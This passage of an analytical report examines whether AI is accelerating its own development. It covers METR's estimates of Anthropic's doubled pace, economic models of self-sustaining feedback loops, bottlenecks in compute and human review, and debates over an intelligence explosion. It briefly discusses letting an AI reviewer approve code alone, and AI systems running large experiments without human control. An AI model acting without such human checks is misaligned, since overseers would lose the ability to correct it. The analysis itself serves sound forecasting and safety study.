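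The capability index broke from its trend at Anthropic, while at OpenAI the loss did, so the two laboratories' results support each other less than they first seem to.

The loss also doesn't show that AI caused the improvement. A comment on *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem. The model it released around March 2026 would then have used two years of ordinary human research all at once, and OpenAI could quickly scale up on chips it already had.

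The timing fits the comment's explanation well, but the size of the drop is harder to judge. Six months at the new rate lower the loss as much as three and a half years at the old one. At the old rate, two years of delayed research would account for only a little over half of that drop, so the extra chips or some other cause would have to explain the rest. But the old rate may be too low a baseline, since it includes the two bad years. If the comment is right, the loss should soon go back to falling more slowly. A fast decline that lasted well into 2027 would be much harder to explain as catching up.

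### Have discoveries accelerated?

If AI speeds up research, discoveries should also come faster. In METR's note *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for changes of pace in public records and found very different results by field.

| Field | Example | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|
| Software vulnerabilities | OpenSSL, a security library: 6 in all of 2025, 39 by early August 2026 | Sharp |
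| Mathematics | New combinatorics papers: 377 in January 2026, 743 in July | Some, but hard to measure |
| Optimisation | Stockfish, a chess program: about 50 rating points a year since 2013 | None clear |

The vulnerability counts overstate the practical change. In the first half of 2026, the number of known vulnerabilities grew 45% over the previous six months, but the number that attackers were known to have used grew only 10%, although attacks can come months or years after disclosure. In mathematics, paper counts are a poor measure of the papers' value. METR went through five lists of well-known open problems and found three that AI had helped solve in 2026, including the Jacobian conjecture, but it considered this weak evidence of acceleration.

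Optimisation is the closest of the three to AI development, because laboratories improve algorithmic efficiency by finding faster ways to reach the same result. METR followed seven long-running records, including the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the least time on fixed hardware. AI systems had made five credited contributions to the speedrun, which accounted for a fairly small share of the progress. Its record has fallen steadily since September 2025 after months of little movement, and uncredited AI contributions may explain some of that. In another contest, to train an image classifier as fast as possible, an AI system cut the record time of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, which is not an unusually large improvement for that contest.

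METR calls the lack of acceleration somewhat puzzling, since AI systems do so well on individual optimisation problems. People may have spent much more on AI to look for vulnerabilities than on AI to improve a chess program, or the remaining gains may be harder for models to find. The laboratories may also be finding better training methods faster than before and keeping them secret. Anthropic's redacted estimates of algorithmic progress could help test that last explanation.

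## When would the speed-up sustain itself?

METR estimated that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, but the company was also hiring people and adding chips during that time. The acceleration is self-sustaining only if progress would keep speeding up after those inputs stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues turn this into a condition that can be tested with data, starting from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe innovation.

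### Why progress fades without help

In Jones's equation, A is the level of technology, here algorithmic efficiency, and L is the amount of research labour:

yearly increase in A = L^λ × A^(1−β).

Both exponents are elasticities, meaning the percentage change in an output that follows a 1% change in one input. Adding 1% more researchers produces 1% more progress if λ is 1, and λ is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. The other exponent, 1 − β, is the self-feedback. It combines two effects: old ideas help researchers find new ones, but the ideas that remain get harder to find.

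Suppose the self-feedback is 0.4 and the number of researchers stays the same. Once efficiency has doubled, the yearly increase is 2^0.4 = 1.32 times as large. But the next doubling requires twice as large an increase, so it takes 2 ÷ 1.32 = 1.52 times as long. Efficiency keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last by the same factor. With λ at 1, a laboratory could keep the doubling time constant only by employing 1.52 times as many researchers after every doubling.

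Cunningham and colleagues cite research showing that the self-feedback is well below 1 in other industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, and that steady progress there has required ever more research. Studies of software and AI methods also put it below 1.

AI agents run out of easy ideas too. In a METR test from July 2026 that Cunningham and colleagues describe, agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model in the nanoGPT contest. They found improvements cheaply at first, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. People's improvements cost more at the start, at roughly $2,500 for each 1% of speed, but their returns fell much more slowly. A laboratory therefore needs a better agent to get past this limit, because running the same one for longer isn't enough.

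### Adding the loop

Cunningham and colleagues add AI capability, C, to Jones's equation. Better methods produce a more capable model, and a more capable model helps find better methods. They call this the core feedback loop, and its strength is the product of the two elasticities along it. Acceleration sustains itself if

self-feedback + (effect of C on discovery × effect of A on C) > 1.

The threshold is 1 because the growth rate falls unless each 1% rise in efficiency raises the yearly increase in efficiency by at least 1%. At exactly 1, efficiency grows exponentially at a constant rate, and above 1 the growth rate itself rises.

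In an invented example, the self-feedback stays at 0.4, 1% more efficiency makes a model 0.8% more capable, and 1% more capability speeds up discovery by 0.5%. The total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, so each doubling takes 2^0.2 = 1.15 times as long as the last. The table compares this case with stronger and weaker loops, assuming the first doubling takes a year and staff and chips stay fixed.

| Total elasticity | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
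|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (no loop) | 52% longer | 122 years |
| 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8 | 15% longer | 20 years |
| 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 1 | The same | 10 years |
| 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.12 | 8% shorter | 7 years |

In the second row, AI saves a century compared with the first row, but the loop still fails the condition. A large speed-up is therefore not evidence that the speed-up sustains itself. It is also hard to tell early on which side of the threshold the loop is on. The second doubling takes about 14 months at a total of 0.8 and 11 months at 1.12, and real measurements of AI progress are not precise enough to distinguish the two.

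If the elasticities in the last row never changed, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 12.5 years. Cunningham and colleagues expect them to change. A loop could pass the threshold for a while and then drop back, which they call a growth spurt. This could happen when AI has improved the parts of training it is good at and the other parts start to dominate. The loop might also speed up only a narrow set of abilities. Finding better training methods takes skill at problems with a quick and reliable score, so those skills could improve faster while abilities that are harder to check and matter more to the rest of the economy improve at the old pace.

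### Two further loops

The condition so far holds computing power fixed, but better models also earn money that pays for chips and data. To include this, Cunningham and colleagues express the core loop as a share of the gap between self-feedback and 1. In the example, self-feedback of 0.4 leaves a gap of 0.6, and a core loop of 0.4 fills two thirds of it. Other loops can fill the rest. Suppose 1% more capability raises a company's income by 0.5%, the company spends the income on training chips, and 1% more training compute makes models 0.8% more capable. This loop adds 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to the two thirds, and the total of 1.07 passes the threshold of 1. The income loop is slower than the core loop, though, because chips and power stations take time to build.

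In another loop, better models may find ways to run models with less computation, such as distillation, which lets a laboratory do more AI research with the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop could push the total over the threshold when the core loop alone falls short. The nanoGPT test suggests that this loop is currently weak. If an agent stops finding improvements after a few thousand dollars of computation, making that computation 15 times cheaper saves money but adds few discoveries.

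### How far is the loop from the threshold?

To compare the condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues combine researchers, experiment compute and AI labour into a single quantity, research effort. The condition for the core loop then becomes

return to research × effect of capability on effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1.

The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort, both on a logarithmic scale. Assuming efficiency has tripled each year, and staff and chips have roughly tripled too, the return is about 1. Each doubling of efficiency has then required about a doubling of effort. The loop sustains itself if each doubling of efficiency also produces models good enough to double research effort.

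They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Across past models, each doubling of training compute came with a gain of about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling efficiency has the same effect. For the speed-up to sustain itself, a 4.5-point gain must therefore double research effort. That is roughly 15% per point, or nearer 17% if the gains compound. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 differ by one point, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research at least 15% more productive.

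Their estimate of the actual productivity gain is 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with Claude Code in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any gain from AI. A little over a year later, Anthropic's staff reported being four times as productive. If the gain in February 2025 is taken as zero, a fourfold increase over 16 points works out to 9% per point, since 4^(1/16) = 1.09.

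Even this is probably too high. The fourfold figure comes from an informal poll and covers only people's work, but research effort also includes the chips used for experiments. The next table repeats the calculation with other estimates of uplift. Its last column gives labour a weight of 0.55 and research compute 0.45, as in the formula Tadepalli used. The 1.7 estimate is a private one by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, quoted by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

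| Source of the uplift estimate | Uplift | Gain per point, labour only | Gain per point, labour and chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | 1.7 | 3% | 2% |
| Kwa's estimate from the amount of code | 2.5 | 6% | 3% |
| Anthropic staff, March 2026 | 4 | 9% | 5% |
| Anthropic staff, October 2026 | 12 | At most 17% | At most 9% |

The October figures are upper limits because they assume the staff's best internal model was also only 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it was probably further ahead.

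These figures are averages since early 2025, but the condition depends on what the next point adds, which may be much more. According to the AI Futures Project, the coding uplift in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. If the models gained fewer than about 7.5 points in that time, the surveys, taken at face value, would put the recent return above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the return to have risen, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

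They also offer a way to estimate the return without surveys. If a laboratory spends its budget efficiently, the share it spends on running AI researchers shows how much those researchers contribute. Older studies of the trade-off between training and running models imply that one more point on the index is worth the same as having 15 to 30% more AI researchers. To reach the threshold, a laboratory would then have to spend at least half of its research budget on running them. No laboratory has published this share, but OpenAI reported that its internal use of coding models grew 100-fold in six months as a share of research compute, so the share is rising quickly there.

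### How firm is the 15%?

If effort still triples each year and the other assumptions stay the same, the threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithmic efficiency has been growing. Published estimates of that growth range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year.

| Yearly growth of efficiency | Return to research | Gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small models, pretraining only) | 0.37 | 42% |
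| 2.5-fold (frontier models, pretraining only) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (the estimate used) | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (whole process) | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold (whole process) | 2.1 | 7% |

The 9% figure is already above the threshold under the highest estimate, but no plausible uplift comes close to it under the lowest. If many new methods need larger training runs, as Gundlach's result suggests, the threshold would also be higher for a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips.

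Two of the economists who built the model, writing for METR, call its calibration "very loose" and intend it as a first draft. They think the most uncertain link is the effect of better AI models on the discovery of methods, and they say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

METR's November estimate of a doubled pace comes from a period when staff and chips were also growing, so it does not settle whether the speed-up would sustain itself. Thomas Kwa's note for METR shows how much those inputs can contribute. If research compute grew eightfold in two years and the uplift of researchers reached 3.5, progress would be 8^0.45 × 3.5^0.55, or about five times as fast, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. More than half of that gain, on a logarithmic scale, would come from the added compute.

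But the doubling weakens the calibration. Dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of effort gives the true return only while progress is steady, and METR's estimate is evidence that it no longer is. OpenAI's pretraining loss doesn't give the return either, because a lower loss can come from larger training runs as well as from better methods. The November evidence makes it more likely that the loop is strengthening, but a laboratory would need to publish its growth in efficiency and effort separately to show that it had crossed the threshold.

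### From twice the pace to ten times the labour

Cotra works in the opposite direction, starting from METR's doubled pace and calculating in three steps how much AI must be helping each researcher.

The first step is to separate the contribution of methods from that of training compute. Capability depends on efficiency multiplied by training compute, so their growth rates add up. If each used to contribute one unit of growth a year, doubling the pace raises the total from 2 to 4. Training compute still contributes 1, so methods must now contribute 3, three times as much as before. If methods used to contribute twice as much as compute, they must now contribute 2.5 times as much as before. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up.

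Next, Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally for finding methods:

pace of discovery is proportional to labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5.

If experiment compute grows only as fast as it used to, labour has to rise with the square of the pace. Doubling the pace takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas faster. Hiring and new chips used to make up for this, but they were only enough to sustain the old pace, so the uplift from AI must keep growing to sustain the new one. Cotra estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that the uplift needed after several months is perhaps 10. Each researcher would then get ten days of work done in a day, which is worth more than a team of ten because teams have to coordinate.

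This is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff report. But that poll is weak evidence, and Cotra's result depends heavily on its assumptions.

| Assumption | Labour uplift needed at the start |
|---|---|
| Cotra's | 4 to 9 |
| Labour has a weight of 0.55 instead of 0.5 | 3.5 to 7.4 |
| Experiment compute rises as much as labour | 2 to 3 |
| Overall pace is 1.3 times the old one | 2.6 |
| Overall pace is 3 times the old one | 25 |

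The last two rows use the ends of the range that would not have surprised METR, and assume that methods and chips previously contributed equally. The row on experiment compute assumes, as Tadepalli does, that Anthropic bought more chips to match. In that case, its researchers may be only two or three times as productive, before allowing for harder ideas.

Cotra's formula also assumes that extra labour can always make up for a shortage of chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses a more general formula that allows for cases where it can't. If labour and chips are poor substitutes (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, with equal weights), even unlimited labour with a fixed supply of chips can only double the pace of discovery.

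The step about harder ideas is the least certain. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, if an uplift of 4 doubles the pace of discovery at first, keeping it doubled would take an uplift of 10 after about five months and 36 after a year. So 10 is a reasonable figure if AI began to drive the acceleration only recently. If AI labour alone had kept discovery at twice its old pace since October 2025, the uplift would now have to be far higher than anyone reports, which is a reason to think extra chips or one-off improvements account for part of the acceleration.

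According to *My picture of the present in AI*, a 1.6-fold speed-up of engineering produces only a 1.15- to 1.2-fold speed-up of AI progress. The gain shrinks at each step because engineering is one part of the labour, labour is one input to better methods, and methods are one input to capability.

Even if Cotra is right about the uplift, the loop may not sustain itself. With equal weights, ten times the labour gives 3.2 times the research effort. Spread over at least 16 points, that is a gain of at most 7.5% per point, half of what Cunningham and colleagues' condition requires. The recent return could again be higher than the average.

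### What full automation would change

In a 2025 report for Forethought, a research organisation, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked what would happen once AI could do all of the research. They compared how fast AI software improves with how fast research effort has to grow to produce that improvement, measuring effort by the number of human researchers. They concluded that software probably improves faster, which means the return to research is probably above 1, whereas Cunningham and colleagues put it at exactly 1.

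With full automation, a return above 1 could be enough to sustain the speed-up, because doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run about twice as many AI researchers. Eth and Davidson concluded that the first systems able to fully automate AI development could produce dramatically better ones within months, even without more chips. Cunningham and colleagues' 9% applies to today's partial automation, so both results can be right.

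The argument is weakest in how it measures research effort. Suppose efficiency grows threefold a year, the number of researchers 2.5-fold and the number of chips 3.3-fold. The return is 1.2 if only researchers count and 1.04 if chips count equally. Counting chips also raises the return needed for the speed-up to sustain itself. If chips carry half the weight, doubling the number of AI researchers without adding chips raises research effort by only 41%, so the return would have to exceed 2. Eth and Davidson treat limited computing power as one of the two main obstacles to their conclusion.

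In a follow-up for Forethought, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate that full automation would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. After that jump, the return to research determines whether progress speeds up or slows down. A loop below the threshold could still produce very large gains in efficiency. If the total elasticity were 0.8 after an eightfold jump, the pace would not return to its old level until efficiency had improved about 33,000-fold.

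### The reproduction number

Mikhail Burtsev, in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a very similar condition by asking whether a small improvement grows or shrinks as it passes from one generation of models to the next. The recursive reproduction number is

R = χ × a ÷ σ.

Here, a is how much one more unit of capability could raise research productivity, χ is the share of this help that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ is how much harder research becomes with each unit. Suppose one more unit could raise productivity by 30%, half of this survives, and research gets 20% harder. Then R is 0.5 × 0.3 ÷ 0.2 = 0.75, and the improvement dies away. If better testing and faster deployment raised the surviving share to 80% with the same models, R would be 1.2 and the improvement would grow.

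In Cunningham and colleagues' terms, R is the core loop divided by one minus the self-feedback. In the invented example with self-feedback of 0.4, R is 0.4 ÷ 0.6 = 0.67 for the weaker core loop and 0.72 ÷ 0.6 = 1.2 for the strongest. Burtsev adds the delay before an improvement speeds up research. If R is 1.2 and the delay is six months, a small gain can grow to at most 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 times its size in a year. More chips or staff can't raise that limit unless they shorten the delay.

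Burtsev also simulates research that gets harder as an approach nears its limit. The baseline is a world without feedback in which broadly competent AI arrives in 24 years, a figure loosely based on expert surveys.

| Strength of feedback (a) | Years to broadly competent AI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 96 |
| 0.5 (R always below 1) | 21 | 74 |
| 3 (R slightly above 1 for a time) | 13 | 25 |
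| 15 (R far above 1 for a time) | 4.5 | 5 |

Burtsev chose the feedback strengths to show different patterns, and no data yet determine them precisely, so these results are not forecasts. They do show that feedback too weak to sustain itself can still bring superintelligence forward by two decades. In every case, R eventually falls below 1 as the approach reaches its limits, though a new approach could raise it again.

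The reproduction number can also exceed 1 for a group of laboratories when it is below 1 for each of them. Suppose two laboratories each get back 0.8 of an improvement through their own research and 0.3 of any improvement the other makes. Their combined reproduction number is 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1. Distillation between companies can spread improvements, but if a follower copies the leader and the leader learns nothing in return, the combined number stays at 0.8. The follower catches up faster, while the leader's improvements still die away. The combined number rises above 0.8 only if the follower's own discoveries reach the leader, for example through published papers or openly available models.

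## What could hold the loop back?

The loop weakens if AI research runs short of something that better models can't supply, such as human attention or chips, or if models improve mainly at skills that research doesn't need.

### Steps that people still do

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, gives the speed-up of a whole job when only part of it gets faster. Let the job take one unit of time, and let p be the share of it that AI makes s times as fast. The rest still takes 1 − p and AI's part now takes p ÷ s, so

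overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s).

If AI makes 80% of the work ten times as fast, the job takes 0.20 + 0.08 = 0.28 of the old time, which is a 3.6-fold speed-up. Even if AI did its 80% instantly, the job would go only five times as fast. With the 3.6-fold speed-up, the part people do takes 71% of the total time, up from 20%. Halving the time people take would raise the overall speed-up to 5.6-fold, whereas doubling the AI's speed would raise it only to 4.2-fold.

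Anthropic has run into this limit with code review. With eight times as much code to merge, an engineer who once spent an hour a day on review would now need eight if each line still took as long to read. Staff also come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. The increase in code has reached outside services too. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, recorded about a billion code changes in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026.

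A laboratory could remove the review bottleneck by letting an AI reviewer approve changes alone, but it would lose an independent check on the code. It could also have people review only the riskiest changes. Anthropic suggests that finding and fixing such bottlenecks may become the most important skill an organisation can have.

The main reply to Amdahl's law is that the human share of the work keeps shrinking. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this into an economic model in which every 1% rise in the level of technology cuts the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. If μ is 1, each doubling of technology halves that share, so it would fall from 20% to 10% to 5%, and Amdahl's ceiling would rise from 5 to 10 to 20. If μ is 0.5, the ceiling takes two doublings to rise from 5 to 10. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*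 (2026) similarly concludes, from indirect evidence, that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough.

The record so far doesn't support a single value for μ. AI took over most of Anthropic's coding in about 15 months, while people still make most of the decisions about what to study.

### Chips for experiments

A fully automated laboratory would still need chips to test its ideas. Economists call two inputs substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it can't. Researchers can partly make up for a shortage of chips by designing experiments more carefully or running them at a smaller size, but at some point they have to test an idea in an expensive run.

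The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are substitutes if it is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. The table shows how much research effort grows if labour increases while the stock of chips stays the same, assuming the two start with equal weight.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
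| 0.5 (complements) | 1.8 times the effort | 2.0 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 2 (substitutes) | 4.3 times | 30 times |

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated this elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that time, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If a 1% change in the relative price leads laboratories to change their computing power per employee by more than 1%, computing power and researchers are substitutes. The estimate was 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes.

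Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw computing power with the number of experiments a laboratory can run on models close in size to its largest. Those models have grown so fast that the price of each experiment has risen faster than wages, even though each calculation has become cheaper. With this measure, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that adding researchers without adding experiments contributes nothing.

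Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Even with the larger of the two error margins that Whitfill and Wu report, the first elasticity is probably between 1.3 and 3.9 and the second below about 0.7. The choice between the versions can decide whether the speed-up sustains itself. Suppose self-feedback is 0.4, as in the earlier examples, AI does all the research, and no work is duplicated. If labour and chips are substitutes, the total elasticity is 1.4, which is enough for the speed-up to sustain itself. It is 0.9 if the elasticity of substitution is exactly 1 and the weights are equal, and it falls towards 0.4 if labour and chips are complements. With complements, an explosion would require self-feedback above 1, which would let even a fixed number of human researchers set one off. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

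The data are weak for both versions. Whitfill and Wu had no year-by-year data on research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. A later estimate for the same year put experiments at 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute. If the true ratio was different but constant, the error would cancel out. If it changed over time, both results could be wrong. The second is especially sensitive to such changes because a fixed ratio means that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changes. The headcounts also include staff who do no research, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites.

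Later work has not settled the question. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* describes the evidence on computing power as mixed. Cotra and Tadepalli assume an elasticity of 1 in their calculations, so their results are not evidence about its value. Tadepalli concludes that rules restricting research compute become more attractive if laboratories have to buy more of it to benefit from faster researchers.

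The *TasteVal* results offer some evidence for substitution, since a model's better choices of experiment saved computing time. But each of those experiments ran on a single chip, while the second version of the estimate concerns runs close to frontier size.

Much may depend on how well small experiments predict large ones. If a laboratory can trust a test at a thousandth of full size, it can run a thousand tests with the compute that one full-size test would need. A fixed advantage like this doesn't change Whitfill and Wu's conditions for an intelligence explosion, but AI systems that kept getting better at extrapolating from small tests would loosen the limit that compute places on the loop.

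### Methods that need larger training runs

Fixed computing power could also slow progress by making new methods less valuable. Anson Ho and colleagues had estimated that pretraining became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which methods produced that gain. They removed improvements from a small modern model and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same loss. Those improvements accounted for a factor of less than 10, and published estimates for other methods added another factor of less than 10.

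Most of the missing gain seems to come from methods whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. The largest such improvement was the switch from the LSTM, an older network that processes text one token after another, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

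Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the training runs of 2023 and could then account for a total gain of 3,360-fold. The Transformer contributed 352-fold, and a better rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more training text contributed another 3.7-fold. Together the two changes made up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

The computing power used to train notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year in this period. Some of what looked like a steady flow of discoveries may therefore have been one old discovery that became more useful as training runs grew. With a fixed stock of chips, that source of progress would run out.

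A laboratory with a fixed stock of computing power could still find a new method as good as the Transformer and use it immediately at today's scale. But it might have trouble recognising one. If a method's advantage becomes large only in large runs, small experiments will undervalue it. This is a reason to take the more pessimistic of Whitfill and Wu's estimates seriously.

Gundlach and colleagues also found that improvements overlap. Multiplying the separate gains from the changes they tested predicts a 21.7-fold improvement, but making all the changes together gave a 7.9-fold improvement. Tom Brown's rule that compute multipliers stack therefore overstates the combined gain from these methods, and AI systems that find many small improvements may achieve less than the product of their separate gains.

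The extrapolation to frontier models is very long, because the largest Transformers in the scaling experiments had only 29 million weights. The study also covers pretraining only up to 2023, so it can't show whether the methods behind reasoning models depend on scale in the same way.

### Inference, data and power

AI systems that do research run on chips that a laboratory could otherwise use for experiments. Suppose the amount of AI labour is proportional to the chips that run it, and that labour and experiments matter equally, as in Cotra's formula. A laboratory that spends 10% of its chips on AI labour and 90% on experiments gets √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.30 units of research effort. An even split gives 0.50, which is 1.67 times as much and the most that any split can give.

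OpenAI may be partway through such a shift, given how fast coding models' share of its research compute has grown. Once research compute is divided in the right proportions, only more efficient models, including distilled ones, can add to the gain. Distillation helps much less with experiments that require training a new model.

A shortage of good data could also slow the loop. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument by Ho and colleagues that most improvements in methods let a model learn more from the same data, in which case data may never become the limit. Models can also generate their own practice problems when a verifier can check the answers. A shortage is more likely in work without a reliable check, such as deciding which research problem is worth a year of effort.

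In the longer run, chip production and electricity limit how much computing power a laboratory can add. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues think that a lack of power or capital, or slower growth in the wider economy, could lower that rate. Anthropic also lists electricity grid expansion, the speed of data connections, and a possible sudden shock to the supply of chips or power.

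None of these authors ranks the limits, but the time each takes to relieve suggests an order. Human review already slows work at Anthropic. Experiment compute could well be next, because a laboratory can start more AI researchers in minutes but needs months or longer to obtain and install chips. Power and chip factories take years to build, so they are more likely to limit how long fast growth lasts than to prevent it from starting. With a shortage of either, a laboratory could still improve its software on the chips it already has. Data is the hardest to place in this order because laboratories publish little about it.

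### Can models learn research taste?

If people keep choosing the problems, their judgement could become the final bottleneck. No verifier can quickly score the choice of a research problem, because the result may take months to arrive and a good choice can still fail through bad luck. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert expects models to level off at research because there are too many possible directions and no single target to optimise. Lambert thinks the best researchers make many ideas work together, which is different from raising one score.

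Anthropic calls it "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods could produce this kind of judgement, but gives two reasons why the loop may be able to proceed without it. The first is that ideas on the scale of the Transformer appear years apart, and most progress in between comes from incremental work of the kind that models now do well.

Gundlach and colleagues, however, estimate that the Transformer alone accounts for about 72% of the efficiency gain they could explain, on a logarithmic scale. A rare idea can evidently matter more than hundreds of ordinary ones. Yet much of the Transformer's value appeared only after years of building larger models, which is the incremental work Anthropic has in mind. A laboratory whose AI systems lacked research taste might therefore progress quickly for years on its existing ideas and slow down once those ideas ran out.

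Anthropic's second reason is that models may acquire taste, as they have acquired other skills they once lacked. People once doubted that a model could explain why a joke is funny or work out what somebody else believes, but models learned to do both. The tests of research judgement described earlier partly support this view. Models have improved rapidly at choosing the next experiment, but there is much less evidence that they can choose which problem to work on.

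Even without research taste, AI could produce a large speed-up. Anthropic estimates that setting research directions is a single-digit percentage of the work. By Amdahl's law, a 9% share would limit the overall speed-up to about 11-fold, and a 1% share would limit it to 100-fold. The limit would be lower if people had to choose among far more ideas.

### Gains that stay narrow

The loop could also speed up while most other work changed little. Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining acceleration depends only on the narrow skills that help find better training methods. Progress in broad skills, the ones useful in the rest of the economy, depends on how much of each efficiency gain carries over to them. If efficiency grows twice as fast but each doubling adds only half as much to broad skills, those skills improve at the old pace. Cunningham and colleagues think this split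 is plausible because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, while a lack of data may hold models back in practical work. They also expect narrow progress to include much of mathematics and programming, so it would still matter outside the laboratory. Some of that progress might later carry over to tasks that are harder to check.

Lambert sees a narrowness problem inside AI research as well. Agents can lower a model's loss, but a lower loss doesn't guarantee that people will find the model more useful. Lambert estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty in post-training lies in gaining the last 1 to 3% of performance, especially without damaging the model's other skills. If that is right, improving a frontier model requires broad skills, and a narrow loop would slow down. Lambert bases this claim on experience training models, not on a measurement.

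### Lossy self-improvement

Lambert accepts that models are becoming central to AI development but expects progress to look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight. A runaway loop would need to be closed, bring larger gains with each cycle and lose no efficiency. Lambert thinks friction undermines all three conditions, and calls the result lossy self-improvement.

Using many agents at once is difficult, which is one source of friction. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents working on different parts of a problem. Some researchers can keep 30 or 40 busy, but very few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks every day. The agents also tend to propose similar solutions because they are copies of similar models. In Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment, a few vague words of direction reduced this problem, but the experiment used only nine agents, far fewer than Lambert's 10,000.

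Companies also have to decide which projects get their chips. Lambert doubts that any company would let AI systems run experiments on billions of dollars' worth of computing power without human control, but considers this the weakest of the frictions. Cunningham and colleagues note that politics and regulation could slow deployment considerably even if the technical conditions were met.

Lambert also compares the current excitement with AutoML, a field that aimed to automate the design of neural networks. AutoML attracted much attention during Lambert's doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, but never changed researchers' jobs. Today's models already do far more than AutoML did. Lambert called it a big leap from improving at some tasks to designing experiments, and the *TasteVal* results suggest that models have since made much of that leap. But each of those tasks had a single score, so the results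 do little to answer Lambert's point about balancing many goals.

The doubled pace at Anthropic doesn't refute Lambert either, because *Lossy self-improvement* predicted that 2026 would "feel like a huge step". METR described the pace with two straight lines, the second steeper than the first. Either a one-time gain from adopting better tools or the early part of a compounding acceleration would produce that pattern. The two could be distinguished only if the line kept getting steeper.

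"Linear" may also be less modest than it sounds. Lambert doesn't name a scale, but on the Epoch Capabilities Index, each doubling of training compute or efficiency adds about the same number of points. Linear growth on that index therefore requires exponential growth in compute and efficiency combined.

### METR's search for bottlenecks

METR looked for these limits during its eleven weeks at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. According to Mowshowitz, METR also saw no diminishing returns strong enough to prevent it. This is the most direct evidence against an early stall, because METR saw internal data that the other authors lacked.

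The finding is compatible with Anthropic's complaint about code review, because a process can keep speeding up even when a bottleneck at one step makes it slower than it could be. But METR studied a company that keeps adding chips and staff, so the absence of a bottleneck there is weak evidence that the acceleration would continue with a fixed supply of either. Lorica also points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where a shortage of taste or broad skill would be hardest to see.

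People also still do some of the most important work. Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". METR found no bottleneck for the coming year, which could be because AI will soon take over those parts or because people can keep up with them for that long.

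Outsiders can't tell which, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Rivals could use a list of what slows a leading laboratory to work out where extra people or chips would help most.

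## How would the strong form be recognised, and when is it expected?

Anthropic and OpenAI have each defined signs that AI is taking over AI development. Both want a warning before a system can build its successor alone, so most of these signs would appear while people are still choosing the goals and judging the results.

### Anthropic's threshold

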